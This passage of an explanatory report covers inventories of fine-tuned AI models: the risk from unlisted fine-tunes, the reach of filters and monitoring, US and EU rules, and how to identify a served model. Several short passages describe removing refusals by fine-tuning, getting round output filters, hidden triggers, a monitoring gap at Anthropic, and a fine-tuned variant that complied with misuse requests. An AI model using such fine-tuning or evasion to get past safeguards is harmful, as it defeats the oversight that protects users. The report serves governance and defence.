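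Unknown origin also makes a model harder to repair. The quickest methods that Seth and colleagues catalogue can patch a finished model in seconds, but they need reference copies of the base model or a related safety-trained model. Methods that protect safety during fine-tuning need the training data. A team without these copies or the data has only slower or more limited options, and may decide that switching the model off is the only sensible one.

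An untested model of known origin is the easiest of the three to deal with. Anthropic's February report includes an inventory of its models and separate tests of two lightly fine-tuned variants. One was Claude Gov, which Anthropic had trained to refuse less often in classified government work. It cooperated much more often with requests that would normally count as misuse, in some cases beyond the behaviour Anthropic had meant to change. Anthropic saw no specific reason for concern about sabotage. Still, it needed a test to find this side effect, even though it had made the fine-tune itself and knew exactly what it wanted to change.

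Providers can change the model behind a name, so a name that was tested can later refer to an untested model. The scan by Bandara and colleagues found a system that used the name "gpt-4o-latest", which does not fix a version, so any test results listed under that name could belong to an older model.

### How ten unlisted models add up

Suppose that an organisation has n unlisted models and that each independently has a probability p of a serious fault. The chance that at least one is faulty is

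P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten models each have an independent 10% chance of a fault, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though any given model is probably fine. To bring that below 5%, each model's chance of a fault would have to be about 0.5%.

The calculation assumes that the faults are independent, which they may well not be. If one team trained all ten models on the same bad dataset, the faults would tend to occur together. In the extreme case, P falls to 10%, but any fault affects all ten models, so the expected number of faulty models is still one.

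If the 10% rate of serious faults comes from the listed models, it may be too low for the unlisted ones, because the listed models went through checks that the unlisted ones skipped. For example, if 25% of all new fine-tunes have a serious fault and the approval process finds and fixes 60% of those, the fault rate will be 10% among listed models but still 25% among unlisted ones. Ten unlisted models would then have a 94% chance of including at least one with a serious fault.

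The people who make unlisted models may also differ from those who register theirs. In the survey cited by *Detecting Shadow AI*, 61% avoided revealing when they had used AI. Somebody who has trained an adapter on client files, or started from an "uncensored" download, has an obvious reason to keep quiet. Other unlisted models are probably experiments that were never used for anything important, which would lower the risk. Research reviewed in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* mostly attributes unsanctioned use to people looking for quicker ways to work rather than to malice. Missing checks raise the fault rate of unlisted models, but the overall difference between them and listed models is unknown.

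The 65% therefore illustrates how small doubts accumulate and does not belong in a risk report as an estimate. To estimate the real figure, an organisation would have to find and test some unlisted models, and even then its sample would consist of the ones that were easiest to find.

### Whether an assessment is impossible

A safety assessment cannot depend on being certain that every fine-tune is listed. No organisation can have that certainty, so requiring it would rule out every assessment.

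Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies a method that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. By that standard, an unlisted model that helps a hospital decide which patients to see first is clearly a defeater, while an abandoned adapter that nobody can reach is not much of one, because finding it would not change the conclusion. The practical question is whether an organisation can limit how much an unlisted model could matter without first finding it.

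#### Limits that hold for any model

Filters and access limits are the usual answer to unlisted fine-tunes. If a filter blocks dangerous text, or a model cannot reach the payment system, the organisation may not need to know much about the model itself. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways of controlling AI systems while they run, partly supports this. It concludes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model but that controls outside it can persist. However, it rates output filtering as inadequate against someone who deliberately fine-tunes a model to get round the controls, and sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment, as only partly effective if that person is moderately capable. Verifying which model is running still works in this case. Most employees who make unlisted fine-tunes are not trying to evade controls, so filters should work better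 on their models, provided that the models' traffic passes through the filters.

An organisation can rely on a filter only for traffic that it knows passes through it, and it can easily be wrong about which traffic does. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters intended to stop its models helping anybody build a biological weapon did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that a flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic wrote its February risk report during this period and did not consider those platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

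Anthropic later ran another of its models over every human message from the period. This flagged 1,197 transcripts, most of them from its own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 that remained and a sample of the others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. This counts against the strong claim, since the company could reassess its position afterwards. But it could do so only because the raw transcripts still existed, and an employee running an adapter on a laptop may keep none. Anthropic also concluded that other gaps of the same kind were now more likely.

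The affected models were ones that Anthropic knew about, on platforms it used every day. A fine-tune on a forgotten server would be easier to miss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. The company is also building controls to stop employees accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A large organisation can probably monitor most use but not all of it, and unlisted models are likely to be in the part it misses.

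It is often better to place a limit on the system that needs protecting. A payment system that refuses transfers above a certain size will refuse them whichever model makes the request. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. A cap enforced where orders left the firm would have limited the loss, even if nobody knew which program was at fault. Access limits do much less when the harm comes from what a person reads. A nurse who follows a wrong dosage from an unlisted model can hurt a patient even if the model has no access to any other system.

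#### Arguing from the most capable model

Companies that develop frontier models sometimes use another kind of limit, based on capability. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, assessed whole companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based partly on access to each company's most capable internal models. Anthropic argues that many of its models are so much weaker than its leading one that they would be of little concern even if they had dangerous goals. If that is right, weak models missing from the inventory would also be of little concern, as long as the company would notice a strong one, which seems plausible when training a stronger model takes a great deal of computing.

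The reasoning works for catastrophes that only a very capable model could cause. It doesn't help an insurer or a hospital much, because a small model can also leak a medical record.

#### Testing a model without its history

A tester who can send prompts to a running model can measure its refusals, errors and leaks without knowing who trained it or on what data. But the tester has to know that the model exists and where to send the prompts, so this method doesn't help with fine-tunes the tester doesn't know about.

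Whether the tests are enough depends on how safe the model has to be. If n independent prompts, typical of real use, produce no serious failures, the rate of such failures is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three thousand clean answers therefore support a rate below about one in a thousand, which may be enough for a tool that summarises meetings. According to the review of DeepMind's safety case, systems capable of severe harm typically have to meet a standard of around one failure in a billion. By the same formula, that would take three billion clean answers, and conventional safety-critical engineering has no known method for demonstrating such a low rate by testing a system's behaviour alone.

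The formula also assumes that the prompts resemble real use, so it offers little protection against hidden triggers. One method of detecting these triggers works less well without the base model's weights, according to Ogawa and colleagues. A test result also applies only to the version tested. The DeepMind reviewers say that evidence about one version of a frontier model does not transfer to the next without controlled changes and repeated testing. They cite the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update to an established security product crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

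#### Unlisted models that are safer than their base

An unlisted fine-tune may be safer or less safe than its base model. In Han and Takahashi's audit, Vikhr-Instruct was better than its base model at resisting misuse and at declining to help with cyberattacks, the latter by 11.6 percentage points. Aegis-SFT-DPO, which came from the same base, was worse than it at both, by 29.9 points on cyberattacks. An assessor who knew only that an unlisted model came from this base would have no good reason to expect one result over the other.

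Even a favourable average would not support the organisation's claim that every model is acceptable, because one safe model does not make up for a dangerous one that serves different users. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU's code lets a developer skip external evaluation if it demonstrates that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. That judgement rests on benchmark results and characteristics such as architecture, and an organisation cannot produce this evidence for a model it doesn't know it has.

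### The claim that survives

Tests of listed models cannot, by themselves, support a safety claim about unlisted ones. An organisation can still make a well-supported claim about the models on its list. It can also make a limited claim about everything it runs, if it has controls that work regardless of the model and evidence that those controls cover all of its systems.

An honest safety statement from a company with 40 listed models might read: "These 40 models passed our tests on 1 December. We searched our servers and supplier accounts for others. Any model we missed cannot make payments or open customer records, but it could still give staff bad advice." This is less reassuring than saying the company's AI is safe, but an outsider can check each sentence.

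The company should also decide in advance what would make the statement out of date. Anthropic's February report lists developments that would undermine its argument, such as a new model fine-tuned with at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one covered. A company that mostly adapts other people's models could reasonably treat its statement as out of date if it discovered an unlisted fine-tune that customers or staff had been relying on. Besides adding the model to the inventory, the company would have to ask why its search had missed that model and whether it had missed others.

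## Which fine-tunes laws and supervisors require to be listed

As of December 2026, none of the main US or EU rules requires an ordinary organisation to list every fine-tune it runs. Most of the rules require listings of other things, such as use cases, complete AI systems or very large models, and a fine-tune enters an official record only if it falls under one of those.

| Who | What they list or document | Force | Does it reach individual fine-tunes? |
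|---|---|---|---|
| Large US banks | Models that produce quantitative estimates, but not generative AI | Guidance without penalties | Only fine-tunes of non-generative models |
| US national banks using generative AI | AI systems, agents and use cases | Suggestions for examiners | Perhaps, through "provenance" |
| Companies that retrain a general-purpose model for the EU market | The changes they made | Binding duties, but a non-binding threshold | Only enormous ones |
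| Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | The system and how they built it | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if the fine-tune is part of the system |
| Deployers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Logs of the system's operation | Same dates | No |
| US federal agencies | AI use cases | Binding on agencies | No |
| Large frontier developers in California | Models released to others, and risks from internal use | Binding | Only substantially modified versions released to others |
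| Developers that signed the EU's code of practice | Versions of their most advanced models | Voluntary | Largely yes |

### US banks

Banks have kept model inventories longer than almost anyone else. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the statistical models banks use to score borrowers, price loans and estimate losses. In this guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 11-7, the agencies asked each bank to put someone in charge of a firm-wide inventory of all its models. They also expected a separate, cross-referenced entry for any variation of a model that needed its own validation, meaning an independent check that it works.

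The rule about variations fits fine-tunes well, because a base model's safety results may not hold for its fine-tunes, so each one needs its own validation. Under that rule, a bank with a hundred adapters on one server would have needed a hundred inventory entries.

The rule no longer applies. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. In its one short paragraph on inventories, the regulators describe it as "common industry practice" for banks to keep comprehensive information on models under development or in use. They add that an effective inventory contains enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together. The paragraph has no list of fields and no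 rule about variations.

The new guidance also has less force. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* calls the change the most significant in this area of supervision in fifteen years. Large banks will probably keep their inventories, since they built them over those fifteen years and use them for other purposes.

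For fine-tuned language models, though, the most important part of the new guidance is a footnote that excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators say banks should use their existing risk management to decide what controls such tools need. A bank therefore has official guidance on listing the regression model that scores a loan application, but not on listing the Llama adapter that summarises the application for the loan officer.

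The boundary is not entirely clear, because the regulators do not define generative AI. The guidance presumably covers a small text classifier that a bank has fine-tuned to spot suspicious payments. But engineers can also take a generative model, replace its last layer and train it to output a probability of default. A cautious bank would list the resulting model, because it produces the kind of quantitative estimate the guidance is about, even though its base model belongs to the excluded category.

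In a passage on models bought from vendors, the regulators consider it sound practice to document, justify and evaluate the changes when a bank has a model customised for its own business. A fine-tune's inventory entry has nearly the same purpose, but the passage does not apply to fine-tunes. It does apply today to, for example, a customised fraud model of the older, non-generative kind.

The regulators said in April that they would soon ask banks and the public for information about managing AI models, including generative and agentic ones, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and does not appear to have come out since.

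#### What examiners may ask

Regulators ask banks about generative AI even though they have no guidance on it. By June, they had begun to question banks about their use of AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for asking these questions. Following an executive order, the OCC calls AI "super intelligence" in the framework, but the term covers the same technologies as before. The OCC (2026) notes that the framework is more relevant to generative and agentic systems, because Bulletin 2026-13 already covers the rest.

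According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework mentions inventories in two places. Under governance, a "complete inventory" may support the work of the board and senior managers. Under purpose, a bank may document what each system is for, what data it can reach and what it is allowed to do. The inventory may link those limits to the system's owner, provenance, degree of autonomy and monitoring. A bank may do this before deployment and again after a material change.

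Almost every suggestion in that summary uses the word "may". The OCC set no new expectations for banks, and examiners are supposed to adjust their questions to a bank's size and the risks involved. Still, a bank will struggle to answer an examiner's questions about a system's provenance if it doesn't know which fine-tune the system runs. Each bank decides whether retraining an adapter counts as a material change, and the drift results suggest that it should count.

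The OCC's framework is also only for its own examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank's duties for a given fine-tune may therefore depend partly on who granted its charter.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider in the EU

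The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission decided not to count everyone who fine-tunes a model as a provider. Doing so would have come close to requiring an inventory of fine-tunes.

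Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

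#### A worked example

The guidelines give an approximate formula for the computation C needed to train a large language model of the ordinary dense kind, in which every weight takes part in processing every piece of text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token, with about two to process the token and another four to work out how the weight should change.

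Suppose that an insurer fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of claims correspondence, about as much text as eighty novels. The calculation is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

Meta has said that it pretrained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. For the 8-billion version, that gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

A third of this is about 2.4 × 10²³, roughly 500,000 times the computation used for the insurer's fine-tune, so the insurer does not become a provider. Going through the data three times instead of once would still leave it far below the threshold. Training a LoRA adapter would take somewhat less computation than the formula gives, because most of the weights stay frozen.

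Both calculations use the same P, so it cancels out in the ratio. The one-third rule therefore depends on whether the fine-tuner used a third as many tokens as the original developer. For Llama 3 that means 5 trillion tokens, which no insurer has. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to treat people who adapt small and large models alike.

#### When the original figure is unknown

Many developers do not publish how much computation they used. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of a fixed number instead. For most general-purpose models, that number is 10²³ operations, the level above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²². For models with systemic risk, the number is 10²⁵, the level above which the Act presumes such risk, so the threshold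 is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

The insurer's fine-tuning still uses only about 1/70,000 of the computation needed to reach the lower threshold. But for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the substitute threshold is only a seventh of the real one, so a company that can estimate the original model's training computation may be able to do much more fine-tuning before reaching its threshold than one that can't.

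The difference could matter for the largest corporate projects. Thomson Reuters' final training run for its larger model cost under $450,000 in computing. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, that would buy up to 225,000 hours. In a Commission example, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips amount to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. On the same assumptions, 225,000 hours would amount to about 4 × 10²³ operations, roughly twelve times the lower substitute threshold.

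This estimate does not establish that Thomson Reuters is the provider of a new general-purpose model, because the run may have used the chips less efficiently, some of the computation may not count, and a third of the computation Alibaba used to train Qwen is probably well over 4 × 10²³ operations. It does suggest that a few well-funded companies should do the calculation properly. The Commission says that few modifications may meet its criterion at present and that it designed the criterion mainly for the future.

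#### What the threshold misses

The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a reasonable guide to whether a model has gained new abilities, but a poor guide to whether it has become less safe. Qi and colleagues undid a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on only ten examples, which takes far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

The Commission's underlying test mentions systemic risk, and the one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat whoever makes a small but dangerous modification as a new provider. It argues that a modification above the threshold changes systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee, and it seems to assume that the original provider can foresee enough about smaller ones. That is a lot to expect when anybody can download and retrain the model, given how much drift varied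 between fine-tunes of the same base model.

#### One model in law, many in practice

The Commission also counts models differently from an inventory. It treats everything a provider does to its own model after the start of pretraining, including quantization, distillation and merging, as part of one model's lifecycle. A provider could have thirty fine-tuned versions of a model in service and still have only one general-purpose model under the Act. The provider must keep its documentation up to date throughout the lifecycle, but this does not require a separate document for each version.

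When someone other than the provider changes the model, the one-third rule applies instead. With fine-tuning services, it may be unclear whether the customer or the provider made the change. The Commission would decide case by case, and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. Customers of these services never hold the weights, so they have a good argument that the provider made the change.

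The law can cover a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission counts a general-purpose model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An insurer that uses an unreleased model to assess European claims could meet that description. The duties would apply only if the insurer were also the model's provider, and an ordinary fine-tune would not make it one.

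A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, including any new training data. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the fine-tune counts as one too, and the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

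### High-risk systems in the EU

The rules on high-risk systems will probably matter to more organisations, because under them even a tiny adapter can make its owner a provider. These rules apply to complete AI systems, not to models. A system is high-risk mainly because of its use, for example in choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit or pricing life and health insurance.

According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, takes on a provider's obligations if it substantially modifies a third party's system, repurposes it for a high-risk use or puts its own brand on it. These obligations do not depend on how much computing the change required. If a personnel department trains a 14-megabyte adapter that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs, the employer may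 well have become the provider of a high-risk system, even though the training falls far short of making it the provider of a general-purpose model.

The provider's technical documentation has to describe how the provider developed the system, including any third-party pre-trained models and how it used, integrated or modified them. This comes closer than any other binding rule for ordinary companies to requiring a record of a fine-tune and its base model. But each set of documents covers only one system, so a company with five high-risk systems would have five sets, none of which would mention the adapters it uses for anything else.

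Deployers that have not become providers have less to record. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it automatically generates for at least six months, as far as those logs are under their control. Public authorities must also register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database. These duties do not require a deployer to find out which model runs inside a system it has bought, although the provider should know.

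An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave companies 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, to comply with the rules for the Act's eight main categories of high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems, chiefly those built into regulated products such as medical devices, have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The duties for the eight categories, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, did not change.

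An employer that trained the CV adapter this year therefore has about a year to prepare its documents. That will be much easier if it recorded the base model and training data at the time.

### US federal agencies

US federal agencies must publish lists of how they use AI. An executive order introduced the requirement in 2020, Congress put it into law two years later, and the White House budget office kept it in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. Most agencies update their lists at least once a year. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The lists for 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses.

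These inventories list use cases, so an entry can stay the same when a contractor replaces the model behind it. Companies' lists of use cases have the same weakness. The inventories help tell the public what agencies do with AI, but they are of little help in finding individual fine-tunes.

### Voluntary standards

Two standards often appear in contracts and company policies, and managers sometimes assume that following either one means having a complete inventory of models.

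The first is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. One item, Govern 1.6, calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, resourced according to the organisation's risk priorities. Each entry is again a system. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests that entries also include the underlying foundation models, their versions, how the organisation accesses them, and where the data came from.

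An organisation that fully followed NIST's supplement would record most of what it needs to know about a fine-tune, provided it treated the fine-tune as a system or part of one. But NIST cannot require companies to follow it, and an organisation can give low priority to small internal tools, which are often the ones that run on forgotten adapters.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how organisations should manage AI, and outside auditors can certify that they comply. It doesn't specifically require a list of models, but organisations must document the resources their AI systems depend on at each stage of the life cycle, including data, tools and computing, and keep technical documentation for the systems. An auditor could reasonably ask to see fine-tunes under these requirements.

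A management-system certificate is weak evidence that an inventory of fine-tuned models is complete, because the organisation chooses which of its activities the system covers. A software company might be certified for one product while its research department trains adapters that no auditor has looked for. Customers who rely on the certificate should first read its statement of scope.

### Models that AI developers use internally

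The companies that build the most capable models have internal versions that outsiders never see, including some that are fine-tuned for research or have weaker refusals. Several recent rules address the risk from these versions, but most do not require companies to name them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original run and the developer's later fine-tuning. A company that adapts such a model does not become a frontier developer unless its own training exceeds that threshold, which is about 200 million times the computation the insurer in the earlier example used for fine-tuning.

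A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, before making it available to others. A version that only employees use therefore needs no such report.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties that do cover internal use. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summary does not have to list each internal variant. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave more detail about variants than the law requires.

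New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended version largely follows that law, including on internal use, and likewise does not create a register of variants.

An outside evaluator may therefore have no official list to start from. METR's assessments of whole companies in early 2026 relied partly on access to each company's most capable internal models, but such access does not necessarily include a list of all internal models.

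The EU requires more, though only for the most advanced models. Providers must assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which starts with pretraining and so includes the months before release. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, which they may know before training is complete. However, the Commission generally counts a model and the versions its provider later makes from it as one model, so a single notification covers them all.

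The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers separate versions of a model. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, which must describe the versions they offer or use and any differences between them in risk and safeguards. Because this includes versions in use as well as those on the market, a variant like Anthropic's Claude Gov would seem to belong in the report if it came from a model the code covers. Developers that have not signed can show compliance in other ways. The code does not apply to a hospital or insurer that fine-tunes a small open model for its own staff.

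## Deciding what gets its own entry and what the entry records

Almost no rules require an ordinary organisation to list its fine-tuned models, so each organisation has to decide when two models need separate entries. Test results, approvals and recalls attach to an entry, so if one entry covers two models, a test of either will look like a test of both.

### Use cases, deployments and weights

Suppose an insurer has one server in Dublin and another in Frankfurt. Both hold the same Llama base model and the same three adapters. One adapter sorts incoming letters, one drafts replies in English and one drafts replies in Polish. The motor claims department uses all three, while the complaints department uses only the English one.

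| One entry per | Entries | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use case | 2 | Which departments depend on AI | Motor claims is a single entry that hides three fine-tunes |
| Deployment (here, a server) | 2 | Where to go to switch something off | Which adapters each server holds |
| Distinct set of weights | 3 | Each fine-tune that could behave differently | Where it runs and who relies on it |

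Suppose the Polish adapter starts revealing claimants' diagnoses. An insurer that lists only use cases would know that motor claims had a problem, but might have to switch off all three adapters to stop it. An insurer that lists weights could withdraw only the Polish adapter, provided someone had also recorded the two servers.

It is best to give each distinct model one entry that lists its deployments and use cases. If staff can also send requests without choosing an adapter, the base model needs its own entry.

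### What identifies a served model

Weights alone do not fully determine how a model answers. A served model, meaning the combination that actually responds to requests, has five parts that an inventory should identify:

ID = H(base, adapter, transformation, tokenizer, chat template)

H is a hash function, so a change to any of its five inputs gives a new ID. The base and the adapter are each represented by a hash of their weights. The transformation is any merging or quantization since training. The tokenizer splits text into the fragments a model reads. The chat template formats a conversation as one long text, with markers showing who is speaking.

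Changing the template can change a model's answers even though the weights stay the same. Some templates insert default instructions, which may include safety instructions, and a model trained with one template may respond badly when a server uses another.

An adapter's hash should cover its settings file too. LoRA software normally multiplies the correction by a scaling factor, s:

W′ = W + sBA

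Doubling s doubles the adapter's effect without changing A or B. The order of merging and quantizing also matters. Suppose a base weight is 0.30, the adapter adds 0.04, and quantization rounds to the nearest 0.1. If an engineer merges the adapter and then quantizes, 0.34 becomes 0.3 and the adapter's change is lost. If the engineer quantizes the base and then loads the adapter, the result is 0.34. Real quantization is finer, but the two procedures still produce different models from the same base and adapter.

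A hash can also change when the model has not. The software company GitLab limits each file in its model registry to 5 gigabytes, according to its *Model registry* documentation, so a team storing a 16-gigabyte model there has to split it into at least four files. The hashes of these files will not match the original's, even though every weight is the same. Hashing each matrix separately avoids this mismatch.

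System prompts (standing instructions that an application sends with each request), filters and sampling settings also affect behaviour. IF4IT's *Govern the Inventory of AI Models*, a guide from an IT standards group, recommends evaluating a model with the prompts and data it will use in practice. But if every edited prompt required a new model entry, staff would soon stop updating the inventory. A workable compromise is to keep prompts and filters in the deployment record, along with their hashes, and to note beside each test which ones the tester used. TechInformed reports that an executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks described an incident in which attackers rewrote an internal system's prompts to steal data. Comparing the hash of the prompt in use with a stored hash of the approved one would have exposed the change.

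### When a provider holds the weights

For a model fine-tuned on a provider's service, the entry should record the provider's name, the customer's account, the training job ID, the full model name the provider returned, and a hash of the uploaded training file. These details identify the job that made the model, but they cannot prove that the provider still serves the same weights.

If whoever writes the entry cannot access the weights file, the entry should give the weight hash as "unknown". The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, recommends this wording. An empty field is worse, because a later reader can't tell whether the hash was unavailable or nobody looked for it.

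The customer should also choose a dated version of the base model when starting a job, because a name ending in "latest" refers to different versions over time. If the customer runs the same job in March and September, the two fine-tunes may have different parents even though both requests named the same base. If the service offers only the "latest" name, the customer should copy the exact version from the job record, or write down the job's date and mark the version "unknown".

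Public downloads have the same problem, since a Hugging Face model name normally leads to the newest files in that repository. The commit hash is a code that identifies one saved revision. A name can still give clues about how the model was made. In "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-bnb-4bit", an example from Ajibode and colleagues, "Distill" refers to distillation and "4bit" to a later quantization. But no software enforces these naming conventions, and *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) warns that unclear names make it harder for users to choose the right model.

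### Hard cases

#### Models retrained every night

GitLab classes a daily retrain as a "patch", the smallest kind of version change, and describes automatic updates to a new patch as safe. That is correct for the application, which can send the same inputs and read the same kind of output, but it is not evidence that the retrained model still refuses the same requests.

Nobody will approve 365 nightly models a year by hand. A reasonable solution is one entry for the series, with a dated version for each night that records the ID, the range of training data and the result of a short automatic test. The test should compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment. If the refusal rate fell by 0.1 percentage points a night, an alarm for a two-point fall since the previous night would never go off, although the rate would drop by 36.5 points in a year. An alarm for the same fall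 since the last full assessment would go off after about three weeks.

It also matters whether each night's training starts from the same base or from the previous night's weights. With the same base, the team can remove a day of bad data and the next version will be free of it. Otherwise, the effects of that day may persist in every later version.

#### Fine-tunes of fine-tunes

An entry needs to name only the immediate parent, because anyone can follow the links from one entry to the next. This works only if retired models stay in the inventory. If a team deletes the entry for a general insurance model after adapting it into a claims model, nobody can trace the claims model back to its base.

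#### Merged models

A merged model needs a link to every parent, along with the recipe. For a simple weighted average of two models, the recipe might be

W = 0.6W₁ + 0.4W₂

A fault in either parent is then a reason to check the merged model. When an engineer merges an adapter into its base model, the entry should record both the adapter's original hash and the new file's, because the new file doesn't contain the adapter as a separate part.

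#### Models inside a supplier's product

An organisation usually cannot see the models inside software it buys, but it should still create an entry for each model the supplier discloses, or one placeholder for the product if the supplier discloses none. The entry should name an owner within the organisation and record the product version, the supplier's answer about the base model, and any contractual promise to announce model changes. IF4IT advises seeking this kind of information where a vendor's model materially affects the customer's risks. A tool that ranks job applicants justifies a lot of correspondence with the supplier, though a summariser for meeting notes may not.

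### The fields, with a sample entry

IF4IT sets a minimum of 29 items for each model, including related prompts, location restrictions and incident history, but not a weight hash. It also lists 13 possible lifecycle states. A large bank may need all of this, but a smaller organisation will probably get more accurate records from fewer fields.

The entry below is for the insurer's Polish adapter. The people, hashes and results are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

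| Field | Sample entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Polish motor claims replies, version 3 | Lets staff refer to the model |
| Served-model ID | 7c41…e09b | Shows exactly which combination the entry covers |
| Parent | Llama 3 8B Instruct, weight hash 5f0e…77a2 | Finds this model when somebody reports a fault in its base |
| Adapter and transformation | LoRA, rank 16, hash b82d…410c; loaded at run time, not quantized | Lets an engineer rebuild the same model |
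| Tokenizer and chat template | Meta's originals, hashes 19aa…03f1 and e6c7…b528 | Reveals changes outside the weights |
| Training data | 38,000 Polish claims letters from 2023 to 2025, names and policy numbers removed, file hash 44d9…c6e0 | Supports privacy requests and recalls of bad data |
| Training method | Three passes, training script revision 212 | Helps explain drift and repeat the training |
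| Licence | Meta Llama 3 Community License | Shows whether this use is allowed |
| Owner | Marta Zielińska, motor claims; deputy Piotr Lis | Gives one person the duty to act |
| Purpose | Draft replies for staff to check; not for deciding claims | Tells testers which failures matter |
| Users | 46 claims handlers; customers receive the edited letters | Shows who could suffer harm and whom to warn |
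| Deployments | Dublin and Frankfurt servers | Shows where to switch it off |
| Tests | 9 November 2026, ID 7c41…e09b, in Polish: refused 91 of 100 harmful requests (base model 94); answered 97 of 100 harmless ones (base model 98); revealed a diagnosis improperly in 2 of 50 letters | Gives evidence about this model and not only its parent |
| Approval | 16 November 2026, head of model risk; a handler must read every draft | Records who accepted the remaining risk and on what condition |
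| Status | Live since 18 November 2026 | Separates models in use from experiments |
| Retirement | Review by 31 May 2027; on retirement, remove from both servers and archive the adapter for seven years | Stops old models running unnoticed |

The approval is conditional on someone reading every draft because two diagnoses were revealed in testing. If the entry doesn't record that result beside the condition, a new manager might think the rule is a formality and drop it.

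If the team trains version 4 in January, the new version can inherit the owner and purpose, but its test and approval fields should start empty because the November results belong to the ID ending in e09b. Systems that attach results to a model's name make it easy to carry old results over by accident.

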